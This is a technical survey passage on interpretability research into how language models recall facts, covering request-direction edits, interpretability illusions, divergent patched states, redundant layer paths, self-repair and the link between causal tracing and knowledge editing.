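Each pair has its own request direction $r$ at every layer. Wei and colleagues computed it from one wording of the question and tested it on two others. They used three pairs to choose the layers and 24 new pairs for the test. With two countries and two wordings per pair, the test had 96 questions, and Qwen preferred the right continent on all of them.

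The direction is just what remains, so it may still contain some of the answer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a plane fitted to six countries won't capture everything the model represents about continents. The problem is greatest in late layers, where the last token's state already contains the answer.

### Deletion, reversal and random changes

Let $h$ be the state for the question about Kenya and $\bar h$ the state for the same question about China. Wei and colleagues measure the coordinate from the midpoint between the two:

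$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + \bar h), \qquad \alpha = r \cdot (h - b)$$

$$h_{\text{delete}} = h - \alpha r, \qquad h_{\text{reverse}} = h - 2\alpha r$$

If the coordinate is 5 for Kenya and 1 for China, the midpoint is 3 and $\alpha$ is 2. Deletion sets Kenya's coordinate to 3, which favours neither country. Reversal sets it to 1, China's value, so it is an interchange intervention on a single direction.

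Any change to a hidden state can harm an answer. For each edit, the researchers drew eight random vectors, scaled them to the length of the edit, and added each to the original state in a separate run. They then compared the edit with the most harmful of the eight:

$$E = \overline{\Delta m} - \max_{j=1,\dots,8} \overline{\Delta m}_j$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the loss in answer margin, which is the log-probability of the right continent minus that of the other country's continent. The bar means an average over questions. A direction with no special role would usually score below zero, because it is compared with the best of eight.

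Even so, random vectors are a weak baseline. Qwen's hidden states have 2,048 numbers, and a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given direction. A random change therefore hardly moves the state along anything the model uses, whereas the request direction comes from a real difference between two states. A positive $E$ shows that the edit does more than generic damage, but not that the direction represents the request.

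### What happened in Qwen

The sign of $\alpha$ identified the queried country on all 96 questions at every layer. Each direction comes from the same two countries it is used to distinguish, so this result shows only that the difference between them persists when the wording changes.

Editing the direction clearly affected answers only in layers 28 to 36, with the largest effect at layer 32. This fits Agarwal's results in Qwen2.5-3B, where replacing the last-token state with one from a question about a different subject reliably changed the answer only from layer 32 onward.

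The model may still use the request in early layers, even though the early edits had no effect. The state at "Kenya" stayed intact, so the last token could get the country from it again in a later layer. The early edits were also small. On average, deletion moved the state by 0.9% of its length in layers 1 to 12, compared with 5.0% at layer 27 and 10.1% at layer 28. The random changes were the same size as the deletions at each layer, so the comparison is fair within a layer but not between layers.

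Wei and colleagues chose layer 32 for the main test before looking at the 24 new pairs. The table shows the margin loss beyond that caused by the strongest random change.

| Edit at layer 32 | Loss of answer margin | 95% interval | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.418 | 1.721 to 2.976 | 0 of 96 |
| Reversal | 7.200 | 5.422 to 8.634 | 15 of 96 |
| Replacing the whole state | – | – | 96 of 96 |

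If both continents are single tokens, a drop of 2.418 in the margin divides the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 11, and a drop of 7.200 divides them by about 1,300. Most answers did not flip even after the reversal, so the original margins must have been very large. If the direction carried everything that distinguishes the two questions, deleting it would make the two answers about equally likely, and reversing it would flip nearly every answer. Replacing the whole state flips every answer, but it also transfers information about the continent.

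The researchers also measured whether the edits changed the continent that the model represents later on. At layer 36, they compared the state's position in the continent plane with the averages for the two continents:

$$\gamma = \lVert z - \kappa_{\text{wrong}} \rVert^2 - \lVert z - \kappa_{\text{right}} \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the state's position in the plane and $\kappa$ the position of a continent's average. Reversal at layer 32 lowered this score by 6,271 more than the strongest random change, with an interval from 3,408 to 8,771. Deletion lowered it by 1,103, but the interval ran from −62 to 2,134 and so included zero. Wei and colleagues had decided in advance that all four effects, on answers and on later knowledge, had to be clearly positive. They therefore conclude that reversing the direction can steer which continent the model represents, but not that the ordinary coordinate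 is necessary for it.

That verdict depended on the choice of random vectors. A second set of eight gave an interval from 185 to 2,293 for deletion, which would have passed. Pooling all sixteen vectors gave an interval that again included zero, and Wei and colleagues kept their negative verdict.

The timing also makes it hard to distinguish the request from the fact. Editing the request direction first affected answers at layer 28. In unedited runs, the state at that layer was closer to the right continent on 96.9% of questions, up from 69.8% at layer 21. Removing the continent coordinates already harmed answers at layer 27. So the model has usually retrieved much of the answer by the time the request direction matters. Editing the direction could redirect the remaining retrieval, as the researchers suggest, or disturb a part of the answer that the continent plane does not capture.

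### Llama and Gemma

Wei and colleagues ran this full test with single-country questions only on Qwen. To compare it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, they named two countries in each prompt and asked for the continent of the first or the second. They built one request direction per layer from the mean difference between these requests, again excluding the continent plane and the selection direction. This direction was the same for all countries, unlike the earlier ones.

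They tested it on 192 questions about 24 new pairs of countries, at layers chosen beforehand. The table shows how much more the answer margin fell than it did under the strongest random change.

| Model | Request deleted, earlier layers | Request deleted, later layers | Continent deleted, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.515 (layers 29, 31) | −0.155 (layers 32, 34) | 6.035 |
| Gemma | 3.280 (layer 24) | −0.148 (layers 25, 30) | 13.270 |
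| Llama | 0.102 (layers 15, 24) | −0.010 (layer 28) | 8.281 |

In all three models, the request direction lost its effect while the continent plane kept its own. The evidence is weakest in Llama, where the early effect held up in only two of four refits with different fitting examples (three were required), and no sustained run of layers showed an effect of deleting the request. In Gemma, the request effect was strong but passed the strictest check only at layer 24, which is later than the layer where deleting the continent began to affect answers. The models therefore don't share a clear sequence in which the request affects answers first and the fact affects them later.

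For Qwen, the researchers added a stricter control than random vectors. They split the six fitting examples into two groups of three in each of the nine wrong ways and computed a direction from each split. The true direction did more harm than the strongest of these controls over layers 29 and 31 together, but not clearly at layer 29 alone. Because these controls also come from real differences between states, the comparison is better evidence than one with random vectors that the request itself matters.

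The late decline applies to this shared direction, not to every direction that represents the request. When Wei and colleagues built a separate direction for each pair in the same two-country task, deleting it still reduced Qwen's margin by 3.092 units in layers 32 to 36, compared with −0.195 for deleting the shared direction. But the pair-specific deletion also moved the states about five times as far on average (80.47 versus 16.38), so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of direction or the length of the edit made the difference.

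The researchers also moved a state within the continent plane from the African average towards the Asian one, using averages from questions that ask for a continent's name. In all three models, this also shifted answers from "African" to "Asian" when the question asked for an adjective. When the answer had to be an arbitrary code, such as "dax" for Africa, the move worked for only one of the 11 sets of codes that the models could use correctly. The plane therefore contains more than a preference for one particular word, but it does not contain a representation of the continent that works for every form of answer.

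### How an inactive pathway can produce the right answer

An edit can outperform every random control and still change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The example below adapts their toy network to two landmarks.

Suppose a network's hidden state has three numbers, and the network chooses between Paris and Rome by computing

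$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

A positive score means Paris and a negative one means Rome. The Eiffel Tower has the state (1, 0, 1) and the Colosseum has (−1, 0, −1). The third number encodes the answer. The first also differs between the landmarks but does not affect the score, so Makelov and colleagues would call it disconnected. The second could change the score but is always zero in ordinary runs, so it is dormant. The table shows the effect of replacing the Eiffel Tower state's coordinate along different directions with the Colosseum's.

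| Direction | New state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −1, Rome |
| (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1, Paris |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1, Paris |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1, Rome |

The last direction combines the disconnected and dormant ones. The landmarks differ along it because of the first number, but the edit also changes the second number, which then overrides the third. The answer becomes Rome even though the third number, which normally carries the answer, still indicates Paris. Deleting the direction by moving the coordinate to the midpoint gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), with a score of zero, which also looks as if the edit had removed the model's knowledge of the city.

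Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP's inner layer has 3,072 numbers but its output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the inner layer have no effect on the output. In the "John and Mary" task, the researchers used DAS to train a direction in the layer-8 MLP to encode which name came first. Exchanging this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Without its disconnected part, the reduction was 13.5%. Exchanging the MLP's entire inner state slightly increased the difference.

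By contrast, a direction trained on the whole hidden state after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. Removing the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads can't read lowered the reduction to 127.5%.

For factual recall, they trained directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL so that exchanging the state along a direction with that from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and exchanging the MLP's entire inner state hardly changed the logits. Finding a direction that changes "Paris" to "Rome" therefore doesn't prove that the MLP stores either fact.

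Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit facts in layers where tracing shows no sign of them, and the same mechanism may explain why. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's weight changes with edits along a single direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part of the direction, their success measure, which is 1 when the new answer becomes certain, fell below 0.001.

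### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects directions that everyone would accept. In the toy network, the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging the coordinate along the remainder lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, and this drop is a fifth of the original effect.

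This result depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Exchanging a coordinate requires a direction of unit length, and scaling the remainder to that length produces the state (1, −0.8, 0.6) and a score of −1, so the whole effect returns. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. But the illusory direction has the same remainder up to length, so it passes the test too. The toy network is too small for this test because its output is a single number and only one direction can affect it. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in their example artificial, since rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction play the role of the third number.

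Wu and colleagues also argue that a large disconnected part is not suspicious in itself. Inputs cause hidden states to vary in many directions, including some that the next matrix ignores, and a genuine representation may extend into those directions. Makelov and colleagues have other evidence besides the disconnected part. They found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

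The reply is most convincing about factual recall. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return the other prompt's answer. With thousands of numbers to adjust, training can probably find such a direction whether or not the model has a general representation of location. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many facts and testing on others. This objection doesn't apply to the task with John and Mary, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

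Wu and colleagues object to the metric used for that task. The logit difference fell by 46.7%, but only 4.2% of answers flipped, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a signal, so a consistent partial shift matters even if it rarely changes the top answer.

Despite their dispute, the two groups agree on looking for directions in the whole hidden state. In Wu and colleagues' replication, a direction in the whole hidden state after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers as intended, compared with 4% for a direction inside the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend working with whole hidden states because every component's contribution at a position passes through them. Wei and colleagues did so, and derived their directions from real differences rather than by searching for an effect. But their reversal moves the request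 towards China while leaving the continent coordinates at Africa, a combination that ordinary questions may never produce.

### Patched states outside the normal range

Combining parts of two ordinary states can produce an unusual one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They also found that, in language models, patching along mean differences, reconstructing states with sparse autoencoders and exchanging trained subspaces all moved states away from their natural distribution.

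They distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is silent in ordinary runs. In one of their examples, a small network classifies a state as A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is inactive for every natural state of either class. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit has the value 0.5 and the other two are inactive. The classification changes to A, as intended, but through a unit that never responds to a real A.

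An obvious precaution is to measure how far a patched state lies from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, does this with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $a$ is the patched state, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of states from clean runs. It flags states with $D > 2$ and labels the divergence pernicious if the patch effect is at least 10% of the original difference. The cut-off is doubtful for long vectors. An ordinary state with $d$ numbers typically has a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 for 4,096 numbers, so this formula would flag nearly every unedited state too. The second criterion also can't separate a genuine effect from a spurious one, since both can be large.

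Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such measures in models where they knew which successes were spurious. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary prompts in the experiment, but some edits activated them. The researchers switched the pathways off to see whether an edit's success depended on them. The tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing between "he" and "she".

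Distance from ordinary states did not reliably identify spurious successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for this purpose, where 0.5 is chance. The spurious successes were usually closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones, perhaps because a planted pathway allowed a small edit to change the decision. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

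Checking what the edit does in later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the normal range of each later MLP neuron in unedited runs with the same answer. They then repeated the edited run with every neuron held within that range and measured how much of the answer's margin disappeared. If $\text{LD}$ is the logit difference after the edit and $\text{LD}_\Pi$ the one with the neurons restricted, their score is

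$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median}\,|\text{LD}|}$$

where the median comes from unedited runs. A score above 1 means that abnormal activity supplies more than a typical margin. AUROCs were between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, they fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activity towards nearby natural states before applying the limits raised most of these figures to between 0.73 and 0.85, but Qwen's on the pronoun task was still only 0.48.

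The planted pathways also show that training a direction on its effect can find an artificial shortcut instead of the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways involved neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of successful DAS exchanges relied mainly on those pathways.

In unmodified models, exchanging whole states never produced a successful answer with a score above 1, and other standard edits did so in at most 0.8% of cases. This is reassuring for exchanges like Wang and Xu's, although Liu and Chen didn't test factual recall. The exception came when they excluded the most important directions in Qwen2.5-7B and trained DAS on what remained. At the last token, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task then had scores above 1. Wei and colleagues also studied what remained after removing important directions from last-token states in a Qwen model. They didn't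 train their directions to change the answer, which lowers the risk, but the same check on later neurons would be worthwhile.

A low score doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of spurious successes that involved abnormal neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only abnormal combinations. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can miss pathways through attention or other tokens.

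Researchers can also discourage unnatural states while training a direction. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between an edited state and the average of natural states that should have the same meaning. In one language model experiment, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural states without reducing the accuracy of the exchanges. Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers of GPT-2 Small. On the pronoun task, at least 98.5% of successes had relied on planted pathways involving abnormal neurons, and the penalty reduced this share to less than 5%. The penalty helped much less when they excluded the genuine directions from the search. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

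Grant and colleagues also recommend repeating an edit in different contexts, because a change that looks harmless in one may alter the answer in another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends something similar, and also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control. For the request direction, researchers could give the Kenya question a coordinate from a question that isn't about a country. If this pushed the answer towards Asia as strongly as the coordinate from the China question does, the effect would have little to do with China.

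## Redundant paths and what high scores leave out

Heimersheim and Nanda show why restoring a state and corrupting it can give different results, using the example of a component C that receives input from A and B. In one case C needs both inputs, like a logical AND, and in the other either input is enough, like a logical OR.

| | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
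| C needs A and B | The answer stays lost | The answer disappears |
| C needs A or B | The answer returns | The answer survives |

Wang and Xu compute each score by restoring a single state, so the scores can miss states that work only together. Suppose the subject is "Costa Rica" and the later layers need clean states at both tokens. Restoring one leaves the other noisy, so both get a low SES, even though corrupting either in a clean run would ruin the answer. Scores can also be high for states that are redundant. Suppose the comma in "Given France, its capital is" has copied the country, and the last token can read it from either "France" or the comma. Both states get a high SES, but the model needs only one of them.

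The same can happen across layers at a single token. Later tokens attend to "France" in every layer, and the answer may depend on information they get from it at layer 3 as well as at layer 10. Restoring the layer-10 state repairs the information from layer 10 but not from layer 3.

### Searching for a minimal set of layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers have to process the subject before a model can recall a fact. They looked for a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer, and called it a minimal path. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German", the search works as follows:

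1. Lock the subject. Copy its state after layer $\ell$ into all higher layers at the same tokens, so that those layers no longer change it. The earliest $\ell$ at which the model still answers "German" is the upper limit for the path. In this example it is layer 9.
2. Isolate a candidate set of layers. The first layer in the set receives the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel", and each further one receives the output of the one before it. At the skipped layers, the subject's states come from a run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Anything that other tokens read there concerns Gates.
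3. Extend the path greedily. Starting from the embedding, jump to the highest layer that still leaves the answer at "German", then jump again from there. Stop when locking the latest state gives the right answer. In the example, jumping straight to layer 5 produced "English", while jumping to layer 4 worked. The next jump went to layer 8.

For each of two models, they ran the search on 2,000 factual prompts that the model answers correctly with a single token. On average, the subject's state was sufficient after layer 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and after layer 7.97 in Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20.

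These layers come well before layer 14, where Wang and Xu's range of subject vectors ends in older models. The results are compatible because locking measures the earliest layer at which the subject's state is good enough to use, and SES measures the latest layer at which a clean state can still influence the answer. Locking also leaves the rest of the network running, so the model can still combine "Merkel" with the request at the last token and retrieve the language there. This means the state at layer 4 can be sufficient without containing "German".

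The paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. Nearly all of them included more than one layer, so recall rarely happens in a single layer. The share of paths that skipped at least one layer was 33.1% in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen. Llama's paths skipped only 0.7 layers on average, so the evidence that recall skips layers comes mainly from Qwen.

### Alternative paths

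Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without the upper limit from the first step, so a path could end in any layer. They found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table gives averages.

| | Steps | Layers skipped | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first path | 5.91 | 0.7 | 4.61 |
| Llama, alternative path | 9.47 | 6.46 | 13.93 |
| Qwen, first path | 7.97 | 2.0 | 7.97 |
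| Qwen, alternative path | 10.47 | 10.4 | 18.06 |

For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative one also gave the right answer. The search is greedy and uses only two upper limits, so it probably misses many other paths.

The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the latest state on the path instead of states about Bill Gates, the first paths hardly changed. The alternative paths had similar lengths but ended about three to four layers later. The researchers suggest that conflicting information about Gates makes the model compute the answer in earlier layers.

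They also caution that an ordinary run may never use the alternative paths, which could be leftovers from training. In such a run, the subject's state is already sufficient by the end of the first path. So the experiment shows that later layers can do this work when researchers force them to, but not that the model normally does it twice.

### When the final subject state is not enough

Once they had a path, the researchers tested whether the state at its end carries everything the model needs from the subject. They used four edits:

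- Knockout: run the path, then replace the subject's states in all higher layers with states about Bill Gates.
- Downstream injection: put the path's final state into all higher layers, with states about Gates in all the lower ones.
- Path and continuation: put the final state into the layers on the path and all higher ones, with states about Gates only in the skipped layers.
- Broadcast: put the final state into every layer.

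The table shows how often the model then failed to give the right answer.

| Edit | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Downstream injection | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Path and continuation | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
| Broadcast | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

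The knockout result means that other tokens don't yet hold a working copy of the subject when the first path ends. This isn't surprising, because replacing the subject from around layer 5 upwards is similar to the subject swaps that changed nearly every answer in other studies.

The failures after downstream injection are more informative. For roughly half of the facts, the final state alone is not enough, which suggests that later tokens also depend on the subject's earlier states, in an AND structure across layers. However, the lower layers in this test contain a competing subject, and the conflict could cause some of the failures. Broadcasting removes the competing subject entirely and still fails often, but it also feeds a processed state into the lowest layers, which never receive one in an ordinary run.

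A more direct test supports the AND structure. The researchers gave each layer on a path Gates's state as input but restored its clean output at the subject. If the model still produces the answer, the layer only has to transform the subject's own state; otherwise, other tokens must get information from the subject at that layer. At least one layer had to pass information to other tokens in 50.1% of Llama's first paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. About 15% of all paths required this as early as layer 0, where the state can hold little beyond the name. Part of the lookup may therefore happen at later tokens, after they receive the name.

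For facts like these, restoring a single state can raise the probability of the answer without making the model give that answer again. A rise from 0.04 to 0.10 passes Wang and Xu's cut-off of 0.05, so a high SES doesn't guarantee that the state is sufficient in the stricter sense used here.

### Self-repair after a component is removed

Tests that remove something have the opposite problem, because later parts of the network can make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured each layer's total effect by replacing its output with one from another prompt and letting the later layers respond.

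In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, although it should be at least as large, since a replacement might also disrupt later layers. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the researchers disabled an earlier one. Late MLPs, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

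So if an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", disabling it lowers the logit by only about 0.6. A researcher who measures only the final drop would underestimate the layer's contribution by a factor of more than three. The experiment concerned layer outputs at the last token, so the 70% figure doesn't carry over directly to subject vectors, but the same method should still underestimate their contribution wherever later layers compensate.

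Some backups are hard to find at all. In the "John and Mary" task, GPT-2 Small's logit difference is 2.57, and disabling the three main name movers lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component when researchers test components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each component's effect twice, before and after disabling the main set $S$:

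$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits after disabling the components in the subscript, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output. Disabling a backup has little effect while $S$ is intact but a large effect once $S$ is disabled, so the backup's score is high. The method separated the eight backup heads from the others with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. Researchers could apply the same idea to hidden states by blocking one path for a fact and rescoring the remaining states.

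### Backup or counterweight

A recovery after damage doesn't have to come from a second copy of the information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it comes from components that were already working against the removed one. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They set a core neuron's activation to

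$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between its values for a statement and for the same statement with the opposite truth value, and $\Delta$ is the second value minus the first. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its ordinary value, at 0 it sits at the midpoint, and at −1 it takes the value from the other statement. The last two correspond to the deletion and reversal of the request direction for Kenya and China.

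They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right answer at different values of $\lambda$. A backup that switches on only after damage would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions mostly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which the researchers call counterweights. Weakening the core automatically makes these components oppose it less, which restores part of the answer's margin without any new pathway taking over.

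This account may be compatible with inactive backups. If a component has $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, it contributes 0 in an ordinary run and 1 when the core is at its midpoint, so it looks like an inactive backup even though its response is linear. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in the "John and Mary" circuit fitted a linear response, all with negative slopes. The question remains open for factual recall, since judging whether a statement is true is a different task from supplying the missing object.

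The same framework shows a problem with setting activations to zero. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false version, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -4$ for the true statement, which pushes the neuron far past its value for the false one. For the false statement it gives $\lambda = 4$, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove.

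Opposition between components is common in ordinary runs too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers tend to write opposing vectors in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The strength of the opposition depends on the previous layer's output, so disabling a layer also removes some of the opposition to it. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the recovery in the "John and Mary" task.

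### Why tracing is a poor guide to editing

Redundancy may also help explain why Hase and colleagues found almost no link in GPT-J between a fact's tracing effects and how well edits to it worked. For many facts, tracing located the fact outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its multi-fact successor MEMIT usually make edits, yet edits in those layers still worked.

They tried to restore the link between tracing results and editing success by making the editing task more like tracing. Besides inserting a new answer, they erased the old one, strengthened it, or trained the model to give the answer it had produced under noise. In another variant, they edited the model to give the right answer when noise was added to the subject, which matches both the input and the goal of tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance in editing success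 beyond what the choice of layer explained.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where hidden states carry information about a fact, whereas editing depends on where changing the weights can best redirect the model. A strong edit at one layer might override what five or ten other layers contribute. Hochman and colleagues propose instead that recall needs several steps, so an edit can succeed at any necessary step, even if the fact isn't stored there.

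Only the second explanation implies that edits should work less well at layers that a fact's path skips, unless an alternative path uses them. Hochman and colleagues didn't test this. But edits to GPT-J worked well at nearly every layer, which fits the idea of overriding better than the idea that certain steps have a special role.

A simpler cause may be that tracing is unstable for individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording. The layer for the Space Needle moved from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, but a measurement that shifts this much with the wording can't predict the best layer for a fact very well.

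Such a measurement also has little to predict. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer succeeded on 98.7% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama-2-7B and 100% in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact. The gap was wider on biographical texts, with 82.6% for the single layer and 89.0% for the best layer per fact in GPT-2 XL. The comparison favours the per-fact choice, because the researchers picked each fact's best layer after seeing the results.

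Comparing the gradients for the old and new answers was a better way to choose a single layer to edit than tracing. On the biographical texts, 74.8% of edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded at the layer chosen by gradients, compared with 68.9% at the layer chosen by tracing. Tracing still beat a random choice, so it provides some useful information about layers on average.

The same holds for diffusion models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edits worked best at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, the region that tracing had identified. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so the researchers chose layers by testing edits directly. Other editing methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, picks the run of neighbouring layers with the highest total indirect effect.

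### What a successful edit says about location

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model based on Llama. They used a probe to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Adding a simple direction at these heads made answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit at 16 random heads did much less.

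When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, however, the random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning the model's attention layers. This weakens the earlier evidence for the selected heads. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of these edits matched the fine-tuning result, though none of the five heads had stood out in the probing results.

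The selected heads therefore did better earlier largely because of the simple edit, which used the same data as the probe. Truthfulness is a broad tendency and may be easier to induce from many places than a particular fact. Even so, a study that claims to have located a fact by editing it should also train edits of the same strength elsewhere in the model.

### Editing from the subject side and the relation side

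The result of an edit also depends on which part of the triple it targets. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) edited facts once as knowledge about the entity and once as knowledge about the relation, then tested each edit from both perspectives. If a model stored each fact as a single unit, it shouldn't matter which part the edit targets. The table shows the success rates for ROME.

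| Model and edited side | Entity test | Relation test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, entity | 99.93% | 96.12% |
| GPT-2 XL, relation | 27.92% | 99.99% |
| GPT-J, entity | 99.99% | 91.37% |
| GPT-J, relation | 30.95% | 100% |

Editing the entity side largely changed the relation side too, although success on reworded relation prompts was only about 74%. Editing the relation side left most of the entity tests unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, four other editing methods gave similar entity scores after relation edits, between 22% and 25%. The paper doesn't report unedited models' scores on these tests, so a model might score about the same without any edit.

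Wei, Yu and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. They also traced facts by adding noise to the relation and found strong effects in the middle and upper attention layers, which they interpret as relational knowledge stored in attention. But attention has to carry the relation to the last token even if the relation is stored elsewhere, so a strong effect there doesn't show storage. The asymmetry between the edits could also arise because ROME ties an edit to the subject's state, which can change the model's answers wherever that subject appears, as happened with Marco Reus and his wife. Such an edit could pass a relation test without changing what the model stores about the relation.
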